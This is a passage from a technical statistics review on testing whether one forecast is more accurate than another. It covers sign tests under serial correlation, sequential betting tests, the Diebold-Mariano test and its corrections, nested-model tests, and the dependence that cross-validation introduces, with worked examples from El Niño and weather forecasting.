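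Scores at different forecast ranges are also correlated. A version that does better at five days usually does better at six, even in the Noise comparison, so good results at successive ranges are not independent confirmation. Geer estimates that the scores for each experiment amount to only about four independent tests, one for each hemisphere at medium and at longer ranges. Even so, three experiments involve about 12 independent tests, which give a 46% chance of at least one false result at the 5% level.

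### Counting fewer cases

The simplest remedy is to count clusters instead of single cases. A cluster is a group of cases that may be correlated with one another but are independent of the cases in other groups. The analyst counts each cluster as a win for the model with the lower average loss in it, then runs the sign test on those wins. If each model has an even chance of winning a cluster, the binomial calculation is exact no matter how strongly the cases within a cluster are correlated. In the example of five-day weather patterns, counting days gives one model 40 wins out of 60 and a p-value of 0.014. Counting patterns gives it eight wins out of 12 and the correct p-value of 0.39.

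Grouping cases into clusters loses a lot of power if the correlation between them is weak. Suppose 50 cases are in fact independent and model A has a 70% chance of winning each one. A sign test on all 50 detects A's advantage 78% of the time. Grouping the cases into ten clusters of five and counting the majority winner in each reduces the power to 50%. Five clusters, like five folds, are too few for a significant two-sided result.

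The analyst must also decide where one cluster ends and the next begins. Cai notes that researchers rarely know this in advance, and calculates that if they mistakenly split true clusters, the false-rejection rate rises with the number of pieces and with the correlation between them. When in doubt, making the clusters too large is safer than making them too small, provided that at least six remain.

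The errors of forecasts made several steps ahead depend on each other in a more regular way. Suppose a forecaster predicts a monthly series three months ahead. Each error includes surprises from all three months, so the errors of forecasts made one month apart share two months of surprises, those made two months apart share one, and those made three months apart share none. More generally, the errors of the best possible $k$-step-ahead forecasts are uncorrelated when the forecasts are made at least $k$ steps apart.

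Diebold and Lopez therefore divide the forecasts into $k$ subseries. For three-month forecasts, one subseries starts in January and continues with April, July and October, another starts in February, and the last starts in March. The analyst runs a sign test on each subseries at level $\alpha/k$ and rejects the overall null hypothesis if any of the $k$ tests is significant. This is a Bonferroni correction. The probability that at least one of $k$ events happens cannot exceed the sum of their probabilities, so the size stays at or below $\alpha$ however the subseries depend on one another.

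Diebold and Lopez warn that the procedure is conservative even in large samples. With 60 monthly forecasts, each of the three subseries has 20 cases, and a model needs 16 wins in one of them instead of the usual 15. If A wins 70% of cases, the test on each subseries has a 24% chance of rejecting. The overall power would be 56% if the subseries were independent, and it falls towards 24% as their results become more alike. Testing only one subseries, at the full 5% level, would instead give 42% power. For forecasts 12 months ahead, a ten-year record leaves only ten cases in each subseries, and a model would have to win all ten in one of them.

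Both versions assume that correlation disappears at a known distance. Real models have biases that can last much longer than the forecast horizon, in which case even widely spaced cases are not independent.

Discarding forecasts to reduce correlation can also lose more information than the correlation itself does. In the ECMWF study, removing one satellite instrument made five-day forecasts about 0.5% worse. Geer calculated that detecting a change of that size would take 424 forecasts 12 hours apart, 327 a day apart or 286 two days apart. Wider spacing makes each forecast more informative, but the experiment would have to last 572 days with two-day spacing, compared with 212 days with 12-hour spacing. When the correlation is weak, it is better to keep every case and widen the standard error, as methods based on the long-run variance do.

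### El Niño forecasts and the random walk

DelSole and Tippett used none of these remedies when they compared El Niño forecasts from the North American Multimodel Ensemble, a collection of climate models from several research centres. The models forecast the monthly Niño-3.4 index, the average sea surface temperature in a stretch of the equatorial Pacific that forecasters use to track El Niño. Each model produced several forecasts from slightly different starting conditions, and they averaged six of these. They focused mainly on forecasts made two and a half months ahead, and counted each month in favour of the model whose forecast was closer to the observed index.

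For each pair of models, they plotted the random walk described earlier, with its 95% limits of about $\pm1.96\sqrt n$ after $n$ months. A change in the walk's slope means that one model has started to win more or less often.

The clearest result concerned CFSv2, a model from the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction. With the bias correction from 1982 to 1998 described earlier, every other model was significantly ahead of CFSv2 within a few years of the walks' start in January 1999. Researchers already knew the likely reason. In October 1998 the centre had begun feeding new satellite data into the system that supplied the model's starting conditions, so a correction based on earlier years no longer fitted. When DelSole and Tippett started the walks in 1982, the slopes changed visibly around 2000, so someone who knew nothing about the satellite data could have spotted the problem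 from the plot.

Among the other climate models, two Canadian ones, CanCM3 and CanCM4, did best. They were significantly more accurate than the rest, and the average of all the models did not beat them. A much simpler method did as well as they did. It was a linear regression that predicted the index from its most recent observed monthly value, with separate coefficients for each calendar month. The regression significantly beat every climate model except the two Canadian ones, and it also beat the multimodel average. DelSole and Tippett ranked the forecasts for 1999 to 2014 as follows, while noting that the pairwise results don't determine a unique order:

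| Rank | Forecasts |
|---|---|
| 1 | CanCM3, CanCM4, linear regression |
| 2 | FLOR-A, FLOR-B, multimodel average, NASA |
| 3 | CM2p1-AER |
| 4 | CCSM3 |
| 5 | CCSM4 |

They also compared individual forecasts from the same model. If these differ only by random disturbances at the start, they should win equally often, and for most of the 12 models they did. In two of the four exceptions, CFSv1 and NASA's model, some forecasts started from older observations than others, which probably explains the difference. In CCSM3, one of the six forecasts was significantly worse than the others. Its atmosphere, land and ice had the same starting state for a given calendar month in every year, so an unrepresentative state would have harmed it every year.

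### Is the test still useful with serial correlation?

Monthly El Niño forecasts are a difficult case for the sign test because sea surface temperatures change slowly. DelSole and Tippett tried skipping a fixed number of months, removing the correlation with a time-series model, and correcting the p-values with Bonferroni methods. None of these fully solved the problem, since forecast errors remained correlated even after 12 months. The conclusions also depended on which method they used.

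They apply the ordinary test and state its full null hypothesis, that the wins are independent tosses of a fair coin. They argue that a rejection is useful even if serial correlation caused it. If A's forecast was better yesterday and wins persist, A's forecast should be better tomorrow, so giving it extra weight should beat a simple average of the two forecasts. The forecaster can then use the test to decide whether to work out how much weight to give.

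This is a reasonable use of the test for monitoring, but the final count is a poor measure of persistence. Suppose A wins the first 120 months and B wins the next 72. The walk ends at 48, well outside the limits of $\pm27$, so the test favours A. But anyone who expects wins to persist should now lean towards B. Counting how often the winner of one month also wins the next would measure persistence more directly. Even then, giving the recent winner more weight may not help. Diebold and Lopez note that simple averages of forecasts often do very well against weights estimated from past performance.

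The argument also doesn't justify calling one model more skilful in general, as DelSole and Tippett do when they report their results. A walk can leave the band because A has a better than even chance of winning each month in the long run, or because A happened to win a few long streaks. If the correlation between signs were 0.5 one month apart and halved with each additional month, the variance of the count would be three times what it is under independence. After 192 months, the 95% limits would then be about $\pm47$ instead of $\pm27$. A lead of 36 wins would be significant by the published limits but not by the wider ones, while a lead of 80 would be significant by both.

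Some rankings changed when DelSole and Tippett recalculated the bias corrections from 1999 to 2010 and applied them to forecasts made from 2011 to 2014. CCSM4, the lowest-ranked model in the longer comparison, now significantly beat three others, including CanCM4 from the top group. The regression significantly beat only CCSM3. With at most four years of data, few differences would reach significance anyway, but the reversal between CCSM4 and CanCM4 suggests that outdated bias corrections had influenced the earlier results. An error that remains after correction can last for years and give a competing model a long run of wins. CFSv2 is the extreme example, since a single change in 1998 probably accounts for most of its defeats.

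DelSole later used the same test on forecasts of average temperature and rainfall over the United States three to four weeks ahead. Each forecast covered two weeks and a new one started every week, so neighbouring forecasts shared seven days of weather. Because the length of this overlap is known, an analyst could at least repeat the test on every second forecast to see whether the result holds.

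### Checking the results as they arrive

A random-walk plot makes it easy to check the result after every case, and each check is another chance for a false alarm, even if the cases are independent. A fair walk that continues forever is certain to leave the band at some point, so an analyst who waits long enough can always obtain a significant result.

Even a few interim tests can raise the rate of false rejections. Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, simulated two equally good probability forecasts and tested the difference in Brier score with a one-sided t-test at the 5% level. An analyst who tested after 150, 300, 450 and 600 cases, stopping at the first significant result, rejected the true null hypothesis 12% of the time. The increase depends on the number of tests, so spacing them further apart in a larger sample doesn't reduce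 it.

Sequential tests let an analyst check the results as often as they like. One such test can be described as a series of bets. A gambler starts with 1 unit and stakes 40% of their capital on A before each case, at even odds. The capital is multiplied by 1.4 when A wins and by 0.6 when B wins. If A has at most an even chance of winning each case, whatever happened before, the gambler cannot expect to make money. By Ville's inequality (1939), the probability that the capital ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is then at most $\alpha$. An analyst who rejects that hypothesis as soon as the capital reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% risk of a false rejection, however often they check.

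In the earlier example of twelve loss differences, A won the first ten cases and lost the last two. The gambler's capital passes 20 at the ninth win, peaks at 28.9 after the tenth, and then falls to 10.4. The analyst could have stopped after nine cases and rejected the hypothesis that A has at most an even chance. Dividing 1 by the highest capital so far gives a p-value of 0.035, which is valid at any stopping time. The ordinary one-sided p-value for ten wins out of 12 is lower, at 0.019, because it doesn't allow for checking the results along the way.

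The size of the stake affects the power but not the guarantee. Staking 40% of the capital makes it grow fastest if A wins 70% of cases. If A wins only 55%, a gambler who stakes 40% will eventually lose nearly everything, even though A is more likely to win.

Runs are still a problem with these bets. In the example of five-day weather patterns, a gambler who sees A win on the first day knows that A will win the next four. The null hypothesis is that each model has an even chance of winning each day, whatever happened before. This is false on those four days, so the test can reject it even if neither model wins more often in the long run.

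Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, deal with dependence by changing the quantity they estimate. Let $\delta_i$ be the expected loss difference on case $i$, given everything that has happened before the outcome. They estimate the average of $\delta_1,\dots,\delta_t$. The gap $d_i-\delta_i$ between the actual and expected differences has mean zero given the past, however the cases depend on one another. If no loss difference can exceed $c$ in absolute value, then for any positive $\lambda$ the quantity

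$$\exp\left(\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{t}(d_i-\delta_i)-\frac{\lambda^2c^2t}{2}\right)$$

behaves like the capital of a gambler who cannot expect to make money. Applying Ville's inequality in both directions gives a confidence interval for the average after every case, and all the intervals are correct together with at least 95% probability. Choe and Ramdas's main version replaces $c^2$ with a measure of how much the differences actually vary, which usually makes the intervals narrower.

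One study compared the Brier scores of FiveThirtyEight's forecasts and Las Vegas betting odds on 25,165 Major League Baseball games from 2010 to 2019. The betting odds were more accurate on average over most of the period, but it took about 10,000 games for the intervals to show this.

The method doesn't assume that conditions stay the same, but its conclusion covers only the conditions that occurred. If A is better during El Niño years and the record contains mostly such years, the interval will correctly show that A did better on average over that record. It can't show which model will do better in a decade with fewer El Niño years. The variance formula at the start treats a favourable run of years as luck, while Choe and Ramdas count it as part of A's real advantage. Someone choosing a model for future use still has to decide whether the past conditions are likely to return.

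Henzi and Ziegel also use bets, but their payoffs depend on the margins. To test whether B is at least as good as A on a yes-or-no event, they multiply the capital by $1-\lambda$ when B wins and by $1+\lambda g/h$ when A wins, where $g$ is A's margin if A wins and $h$ is B's margin if B wins. In the earlier example with the overconfident forecast of 0.99, $g/h$ is 0.04 under log loss, so a bet on A loses money on average even though A wins 90% of the cases.

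Their null hypothesis is that B is at least as good as A in every case, given what the forecasters knew at the time. Rejecting it shows only that A was better in some situations. That may be enough when A is a new method and B an established benchmark, but Choe and Ramdas argue that people comparing two unrelated forecasters would rarely believe the null hypothesis even before the test.

Forecasts several steps ahead overlap again, since the analyst must place new bets before learning the results of earlier ones. Henzi and Ziegel run a separate series of bets on each subseries and average the capital, which preserves the guarantee but lowers the power. They tested rain forecasts for four European airports, using about five years of held-out data. For five-day forecasts at Zurich, one method had a Brier score of 0.156 and the other 0.165. The Diebold-Mariano test gave a p-value below 0.0001,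 while the capital reached 15, short of the 20 needed to reject at the 5% level.

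## The Diebold-Mariano test and how it differs

The Diebold-Mariano test keeps every case in a correlated series and widens the standard error to allow for the correlation. Its null hypothesis is that the mean loss difference is zero, so it uses the size of each difference, which the sign test ignores. Diebold and Mariano designed it for almost any loss, including asymmetric ones, and for forecast errors that may be biased, non-normal, or correlated over time and between the two models.

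### The statistic step by step

The analyst first averages the $n$ loss differences to get $\bar d$. The next step is to measure how far differences $j$ steps apart move together, using the sample autocovariance:

$$\hat\gamma_j=\frac1n\sum_{i=j+1}^{n}(d_i-\bar d)(d_{i-j}-\bar d).$$

At $j=0$ this is the ordinary variance. The long-run variance adds the autocovariances, doubled because each pair of cases enters the variance of a sum twice:

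$$\hat\omega^2=\hat\gamma_0+2\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\hat\gamma_j.$$

For forecasts made $k$ steps ahead, Diebold and Mariano stop at lag $k-1$, because the errors of the best possible forecasts are uncorrelated beyond that distance. The test statistic is the mean divided by its standard error,

$$DM=\frac{\bar d}{\hat\omega/\sqrt n},$$

and the analyst compares it with a standard normal distribution, rejecting at the two-sided 5% level beyond ±1.96.

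Diebold (2012), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, calls the Diebold-Mariano test "almost embarrassingly" simple. It is a large-sample test of whether a series has mean zero. Its main assumption is that the loss differences are covariance stationary, meaning that their mean, variance and autocovariances stay the same over time. The losses themselves need not be stable. If inflation becomes harder to forecast, both models' losses may rise, but an equal rise cancels in the difference. The analyst can check the assumption by plotting the differences and looking for trends or breaks.

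For one-step-ahead forecasts, the long-run variance is $\hat\gamma_0$. The test then differs from the paired t-test only in that $\hat\gamma_0$ uses a divisor of $n$ instead of $n-1$, and the p-value comes from the normal distribution instead of Student's t. For the twelve loss differences in the example, the t-test gave $t=-0.74$ with a p-value of 0.47, and the Diebold-Mariano statistic is $-0.77$ with a p-value of 0.44.

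### A hundred correlated differences

Autocorrelation can make a significant result insignificant. Suppose 100 loss differences have mean 0.2 and standard deviation 1, with autocorrelations of 0.5 at lag 1, 0.25 at lag 2, and so on, halving at each lag. The paired t-test uses a standard error of 0.1 and gives $t=2.0$, which is just significant at the 5% level. But the autocorrelations add up to 1, so the long-run variance is $1+2\times1=3$. The correct standard error is $\sqrt{3/100}$, or 0.173, and the Diebold-Mariano statistic is only 1.15.

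That value uses all the autocorrelations. In practice the analyst has to stop at some lag, and stopping too soon leaves the standard error too small:

| Lags included | Long-run variance | Statistic | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.046 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.41 | 0.157 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 1.26 | 0.206 |
| 4 | 2.88 | 1.18 | 0.238 |
| All | 3.00 | 1.15 | 0.248 |

If these were two-step-ahead forecasts, the usual rule would include one lag and leave out half of the extra variance. The rule is correct for the best possible forecasts, but real models' errors persist for longer.

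### A sign test that tolerates autocorrelation

The same method works for counting wins. The analyst replaces each loss difference with its sign, $s_i=1$ for a win by A and $s_i=-1$ for a win by B, and calculates the long-run variance $\hat\omega_s^2$ of the signs. The test statistic is

$$z=\frac{\sqrt n\,\bar s}{\hat\omega_s},\qquad \bar s=\frac{2K}{n}-1,$$

where $K$ is again the number of wins for A. Any tied case should stay in the series as a zero, because removing it would bring the cases on either side a step closer together. If the signs are uncorrelated, their long-run variance is 1 under the null hypothesis, and $z$ is the sign test's usual normal approximation without the continuity correction.

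If the 100 differences are normal, the arcsine formula gives correlations between their signs of 0.33, 0.16 and 0.08 at the first three lags. Over all lags, autocorrelation multiplies the variance of the win count by about 2.3, compared with 3 for the variance of the mean.

Suppose A wins 61 of the 100 cases. The ordinary sign test gives a p-value of 0.035. Allowing for autocorrelation reduces $z$ from 2.2 to 1.45 and raises the p-value to about 0.15.

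Autocorrelation reduces the precision of the count less than that of the mean, so it narrows the gap in power between the two tests. In this example, the sign test needs about 121 cases for every 100 that a test of the mean needs, compared with 157 when the differences are independent and normal.

But the adjusted sign test is no longer exact, because its p-value relies on a normal approximation and an estimated variance. In the earlier example of five-day weather patterns, one model won 40 days out of 60. The true long-run variance of the signs is 5, which gives $z=1.15$ and a p-value of 0.25. The exact calculation, which counts the 12 patterns, gives 0.39. An analyst who also had to estimate the variance from those 60 days could get a p-value even further from 0.39.

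The adjusted test keeps the sign test's null hypothesis, and no single case can dominate the result, however large its loss. This makes the test useful for a long, autocorrelated series of heavy-tailed losses, where both the binomial calculation and a test of the mean are unreliable.

### Corrections for small samples

In small samples, the estimated long-run variance is usually too low. The autocovariances measure deviations from the sample mean, which itself moves towards the data. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold proposed a correction in 1997, which multiplies the statistic by

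$$\sqrt{\frac{n+1-2k+k(k-1)/n}{n}}$$

and compares the result with Student's t distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom. If the differences are in fact uncorrelated, the fraction under the square root is exactly the average ratio of the estimated long-run variance to the true one. With 16 forecasts made two steps ahead, the correction multiplies the statistic by 0.91. With 16 made six steps ahead, it multiplies it by 0.66.

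Diebold and Mariano's 1995 simulations showed that their test rejects a true null hypothesis too often in small samples, especially when forecast errors are serially correlated. Luger's simulations, whose results for independent cases were described earlier, used a very similar design and also covered two-step-ahead forecasts. The table gives the false-rejection rates for those forecasts at a nominal 5% level. The ranges cover six combinations of serial correlation and correlation between the models. The last column gives rates calculated from the binomial distribution for a sign test at the 2.5% level on each of two subseries of alternate cases.

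| Cases | Diebold-Mariano | With the 1997 correction | Sign-flipping test | Sign test on two subseries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 21.5–23.7% | 10.7–12.1% | 4.4–5.1% | 0% |
| 16 | 11.6–13.3% | 6.6–7.4% | 4.4–5.3% | at most 1.6% |
| 32 | 7.6–8.7% | 6.4–7.1% | 4.4–5.5% | at most 4.3% |
| 64 | 6.2–6.8% | 5.4–6.3% | 4.6–5.4% | at most 4.0% |

The correction removes much, but not all, of the problem. Luger's sign-flipping test also splits the cases into two subseries and uses the larger of the two statistics, which keeps its size close to 5% throughout.

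Splitting the cases reduces power. In one setting, Luger gave one model half the mean squared error of the other, with moderate serial correlation and no correlation between the models' errors. With 64 cases, the sign-flipping test detected the difference 50% of the time. The Diebold-Mariano test detected it 62% of the time with critical values adjusted to give the right size. The sign test on two subseries would detect it at most roughly 27% of the time.

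### Negative variances

The estimated long-run variance can be negative, which leaves the statistic undefined. For example, suppose model A wins all four cases in a comparison of two-step-ahead forecasts, with loss differences of 3, 1, 3 and 1. Their mean is 2 and $\hat\gamma_0=1$. Neighbouring differences lie on opposite sides of the mean, so $\hat\gamma_1=-0.75$ and the variance estimate is $\hat\gamma_0+2\hat\gamma_1=1-1.5=-0.5$.

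Diebold and Mariano expected negative estimates of the long-run variance to be rare, and they are for forecasts two steps ahead. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, found that they are common at longer horizons. In their simulations of six-step-ahead forecasts, the estimate was negative about 20% of the time with 16 cases and over 40% with eight. In simulations based on a published study of euro-area inflation, with 21 forecasts made 12 quarters ahead, about a third of the estimates were negative.

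Diebold and Mariano suggested treating a negative variance estimate as zero, which makes the statistic infinite, so a two-sided test automatically rejects. Harvey and colleagues found that this could produce false rejections almost half the time at a nominal 10% level. Not rejecting when the estimate is negative is safer, although the false rejection rate still reached about 16% in some settings.

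Another remedy is to give distant lags less weight. The Bartlett method multiplies the autocovariance at lag $j$ by $1-j/(m+1)$, where $m$ is the last lag included, and the resulting variance estimate is never negative. For the four differences above, the estimate is 0.25. But the smaller weights understate persistent correlation. In the example with 100 differences, four lags with Bartlett weights give a statistic of 1.34, compared with 1.18 for equal weights. In Harvey and colleagues' simulations, a test that always used Bartlett weights could reject a true null hypothesis almost half the time.

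Coroneo and Iacone's 2016 method performed best at longer horizons. It estimates the long-run variance of the loss differences from the strength of their $m$ slowest cycles, so the estimate is never negative. The analyst then compares the statistic with Student's t distribution with $2m$ degrees of freedom. With 64 cases and four cycles, the 5% critical value is 2.31 instead of 1.96, which allows for the uncertainty of estimating the variance from so few cycles. At a nominal 10% level, the false-rejection rate stayed below 12%, except with eight highly correlated cases. For one-step forecasts, Harvey and colleagues still recommend the 1997 correction, because it has more power and the negative-variance problem doesn't arise.

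*ForeComp* (Shin and Schor, 2026) describes an R package that offers both the standard critical values and ones that allow for a noisy variance estimate, which makes the latter easy to use. The package also plots how the result depends on the number of lags or cycles, and how that choice trades size against power. An analyst should not rely on a result that is significant only for a narrow range of these settings.

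### Forecasts or models?

Diebold insists that the test compares forecasts, not models. One of his examples compares two inflation forecasts, neither of which need come from a model. One is from a survey of professionals, and the other is inferred from the prices of inflation-indexed bonds. The survey has a mean squared error of 1.80 and the bonds 1.92, and the test assesses whether that difference could be due to luck.

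Most researchers have instead used the test to choose between two models. They take a complete historical data set, repeatedly fit both models to its earlier part, and forecast the next observation. Diebold objects that this wastes data. If the question is which model better describes the process that generated the data, methods that fit each model to the full sample are usually more powerful. These methods guard against overfitting by penalising extra parameters. For linear regression with normal errors, the Akaike criterion multiplies the in-sample mean squared error by $e^{2q/n}$, where $q$ is the number of parameters and $n$ the number of cases. With 100 cases and five parameters, that adds about 11%.

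Hansen and Timmermann's reply, *Comment*, defends held-out comparisons because searching through many models is less likely to produce a spurious success on held-out data than on the data used for fitting. They simulated 50 observations of pure noise and tried regressions with four irrelevant predictors. On the data used for fitting, a single regression had a 5% chance of beating a benchmark with no predictors by a set margin. On fresh data, the chance reached 5% only when they searched all 4,845 ways of choosing four predictors from 20.

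This protection is limited because an analyst who tries several dates for splitting the data and reports the most favourable result can more than quadruple a 5% false-rejection rate, as Hansen and Timmermann found in earlier work. Diebold accepts that held-out comparisons can show when and why a model did well, for example in recessions but not in expansions. For that purpose the analyst should use the figures available at the time, since statistical agencies often revise economic data later.

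Much of this dispute is irrelevant to a forecaster choosing between two existing forecasts, because full-sample criteria cannot be applied to a survey or a proprietary system. The dispute matters when someone uses held-out losses to draw conclusions about the models themselves. In 1996, Kenneth West addressed that problem with a test whose null hypothesis is that the models would have equal expected losses if their parameters had their best possible values. The observed losses come from estimated parameters, so the standard error may have to include the uncertainty in those estimates. Diebold and Lopez note that the two approaches can disagree when the estimation sample is small, but that their statistics become identical as that sample grows relative to the number of forecasts. When the models are estimated by least squares and compared on squared error, the best parameters minimise the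 expected loss, so small errors in them barely change it. In large samples, the ordinary standard error is then enough if the models are not nested.

### Nested models

One model is nested in another if it is a special case of the other. Suppose each outcome is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation 1. Model B always forecasts zero. Model A forecasts the average of the last 25 outcomes, so it allows for any mean, including zero.

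If $\mu$ is zero, the models are equally good in West's sense, because A would also forecast zero if it used the true mean. But A has to estimate the mean, which adds $1/25$ to its expected squared error, so the expected losses are 1.04 for A and 1.00 for B. A has the smaller loss in only 46.8% of cases, so with enough data the sign test will favour B too.

Estimating the parameter from more data makes the two forecasts more alike, which creates the same problem that Vuong's test has with nearly identical models. *Novel approach to predictive accuracy testing in nested environments* explains that when the smaller model is true, the loss differences and their variance both shrink to zero, so the Diebold-Mariano statistic need not follow a normal distribution.

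Clark and West (2005), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, correct for the noise that the larger model adds. Let $f_A$ and $f_B$ be the forecasts and $e_B$ the smaller model's error. Then

$$d=e_B^2-e_A^2=2e_B(f_A-f_B)-(f_A-f_B)^2.$$

If the smaller model is true and we ignore its estimation error, nothing known beforehand can predict $e_B$, so the first term averages zero. The second term is never positive, so it biases the comparison against the larger model. To correct for this, the analyst adds $(f_A-f_B)^2$ to each loss difference and tests whether the adjusted mean is zero. *A Comparison of Some Out-of-sample Tests of Predictability in Iterated Multi-step-ahead Forecasts* (2016) reports that the median size of this test across 252 simulation results was 8.8% at a nominal 10% level.

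The adjusted test can favour a model whose forecasts are worse. If $\mu=0.1$, the expected squared errors are 1.04 for A and 1.01 for B, yet the adjusted difference averages 0.02 in A's favour. Favouring A's model is correct in the sense that the true mean isn't zero, but B's forecast is the better one to use because its expected squared error is lower.

### Giacomini and White's conditional test

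Giacomini and White (2003), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, evaluate forecasting methods, where a method includes the model, the estimation procedure and the data used for estimation. If a method always uses the last 25 observations, its estimation error never disappears, so the test includes that error in the comparison. Using a fixed number of observations also avoids the difficulty with nested models, because the two forecasts stay different however long the evaluation continues.

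In the example, when $\mu=0.2$, B's expected squared error is $1+0.2^2=1.04$, the same as A's. The mean loss difference is then zero even though B's model is wrong, because ignoring the true mean adds as much expected squared error as estimating it does.

The choice of estimation window can matter as much as the choice of model. In Luger's comparison of Canadian interest-rate forecasts, the Diebold-Mariano p-value for squared errors was 0.53 with a 12-month window and 0.017 with a 60-month window. The longer window also left fewer months to forecast, so the window itself may not explain all of the change.

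Giacomini and White also test a stricter null hypothesis, that the expected loss difference is zero in every period given everything known when the forecasts were made. The analyst chooses some information available beforehand, such as the previous loss difference, and checks whether it helps predict the next loss difference. Suppose A's average loss is lower by 0.1 in summer, and B's is lower by 0.1 in winter. The mean difference over the whole year is zero, so the null hypothesis of the ordinary Diebold-Mariano test is true. A conditional test that includes the season can detect the pattern, and a forecaster could then use A in summer and B in winter.

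They used the test to compare methods for forecasting eight American economic series from a data set of 146 variables. For four price indexes, they could not distinguish the three main methods from a simple forecast based on each index's own past values. For four measures of real activity, Bayesian shrinkage, which pulls estimated coefficients towards prior values, did best.

Zhu and Timmermann object that the conditional null hypothesis generally cannot hold when forecasts use estimated parameters. The example with $\mu=0.2$ shows why. If A's estimate of the mean is $f$, the expected loss difference on the next case is

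$$0.2^2-(f-0.2)^2.$$

A's expected loss is lower by 0.04 when $f=0.2$ and higher by 0.05 when $f=0.5$. The two methods' expected losses are equal only when $f$ is 0 or 0.4. The methods are equally accurate on average but almost never in a particular period. The objection does not affect the ordinary Diebold-Mariano null hypothesis, which concerns only the average.

The conditional hypothesis can hold in special cases. Suppose the outcomes are tosses of a fair coin, scored 0 or 1, and one forecaster always predicts 0 while the other repeats the last result. Each has an expected squared error of 0.5 on the next toss, whatever has happened before. McCracken (2020), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, gives another simple example but stresses how unlikely such cases are. In McCracken's simulations the test could have the right size, but its power was typically low. A non-significant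 result is therefore poor evidence that the hypothesis holds. The test is more useful for finding a variable that predicts which method will do better.

### Low power and rejections in the wrong direction

The ordinary Diebold-Mariano test can have low power too. In the example with 100 correlated differences, if the true mean is 0.2, the test detects A's advantage only 21% of the time. Reaching 80% power would take about 590 cases, compared with 196 if the differences were independent.

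When power is this low, some significant results favour the worse model. If A's true advantage is only 0.05, the test rejects about 6% of the time, and one in five of those rejections favours B. The paired t-test ignores the autocorrelation, so it would reject 28% of the time, and more than a quarter of those rejections would favour B.

These figures assume normal sampling errors. When large losses are rare, results that favour the less cautious model can be in the wrong direction more often than results that favour the more cautious one, as in Coelho's comparisons of financial risk forecasts.

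If two forecasts cost the same, switching is free, and there is no other reason to favour either, the sensible choice is the one with the lower average loss, even if the difference isn't significant. Keeping an old benchmark until a rival is significantly better favours the benchmark, and when the test has low power, that preference can last for years.

### Performance that changes over time

A model's advantage may also reverse over time. Suppose that in 200 independent loss differences with standard deviation 1, the mean is 0.5 for the first 100 cases and −0.5 for the rest. The overall mean is zero, and each model wins about half the cases, so neither the Diebold-Mariano test nor the sign test is likely to reject equal accuracy. Averages over shorter periods can reveal the change. In a block of 50 cases from the first half, the mean of 0.5 is about 3.5 standard errors from zero. Testing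 all four such blocks at a threshold of 2.5 standard errors keeps the overall risk of a false rejection at about 5%.

*A robust test for equal predictive accuracy* (Demetrescu, Hanck and Hoga, 2026) presents a test that uses rolling windows instead of separate blocks. Some of the many overlapping averages will be large by chance, so the critical values come from a Gumbel distribution, which describes the largest of many random values.

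The windows are short compared with the whole evaluation period, which makes the test robust to estimation noise even if the analyst doesn't know how the forecasts were made. Errors in parameters estimated from a long record are small next to the sampling noise in a short window, so they have little effect on the false-rejection rate. Demetrescu and colleagues also adapt the test to periods of changing volatility. In the example of 200 cases, windows from the second half would favour B, and a forecaster choosing a model for the next case needs to know that.

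## What cross-validation does to the count of wins

Cross-validation can make wins dependent even when the cases are independent draws, because the analyst uses each case both to test some models and to train others. The binomial calculation is then not exact. The count may also measure something other than what the analyst intended.

### One split and one pair of models

A single split avoids the problem, because independent test cases that played no part in the fitting give an exactly binomial count of wins.

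The sign test's result applies only to the two fitted models. Suppose two training procedures, A and B, are equally good overall, but half of all training sets give A's model a win probability of 0.6 and the other half give it 0.4. A sign test on 210 test cases will then find a significant difference about 82% of the time. Nearly all of these results are correct about the fitted models, but an analyst who concludes that one procedure is better is always wrong. Nadeau and Bengio (1999), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, complained that most tests used to compare learning algorithms ignored this variation between training sets.

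### What the folds share

In ten-fold cross-validation with 100 cases, any two of the ten training sets share 80 of their 90 cases. Each case is used to test one pair of models and to train the other nine pairs.

Given a fold's two fitted models, the number of wins in that fold is still binomial. Adding up the wins across folds is a problem because the cases used to test the models in fold 1 also help to fit the models in fold 2, and vice versa.

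In an extreme example, an analyst compares two models on 100 tosses of a fair coin, using leave-one-out cross-validation (100 folds of one toss each). Model A forecasts whichever side was more common in its training data, and model B forecasts the other side. Each has an even chance of being right on a new toss, whatever the training data.

If the tosses split 50–50, holding out a head leaves 49 heads and 50 tails, so A forecasts tails and is wrong. Holding out a tail makes A forecast heads, which is also wrong, so B wins all 100 cases. If the split is uneven, A wins as many cases as there are tosses of the more common side. An even split has a probability of 8.0%, and 61 or more tosses of one side has a probability of 3.5%, so the sign test rejects 11.5% of the time, compared with 3.5% for 100 separate test cases. A wins 50 cases on average either way, but cross-validation raises the standard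 deviation of its count from 5 to 15.

Few real models change their forecasts so completely when one case changes. But overlap between data sets can cause false positives even when nobody trains a model. In *Does cross-validation work in telling rankings apart?*, Sziklai, Baranyi and Héberger (2024) compared rankings by their distance from a reference ranking, recomputing the distances after leaving out part of the data. With eight folds, any two of the reduced data sets share at least about three-quarters of the original items. A Wilcoxon test on the eight pairs of distances was the most effective method overall, but it had a high rate of false positives.

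### Three questions about two models

An analyst who runs cross-validation could be asking any of three questions:

| Question | What the answer covers | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Does this fitted model beat that one? | Two fitted models | Wins on one untouched test set |
| Do the K fitted pairs differ on average? | The models from this run of cross-validation | Held-out results from all the folds, if the models are stable enough |
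| Is one training procedure better on new data from the same source? | All training sets of a given size | Results that allow for variation between training sets |

Williams distinguishes comparing fitted predictors from comparing learning algorithms, and notes that researchers test algorithms much more rarely. A hospital choosing between two finished diagnostic models needs to compare fitted predictors, while a researcher recommending a training method to other hospitals needs to compare learning algorithms. The average over the K fitted pairs lies between these two aims. Few people care about it for its own sake, but it is often the easiest to estimate.

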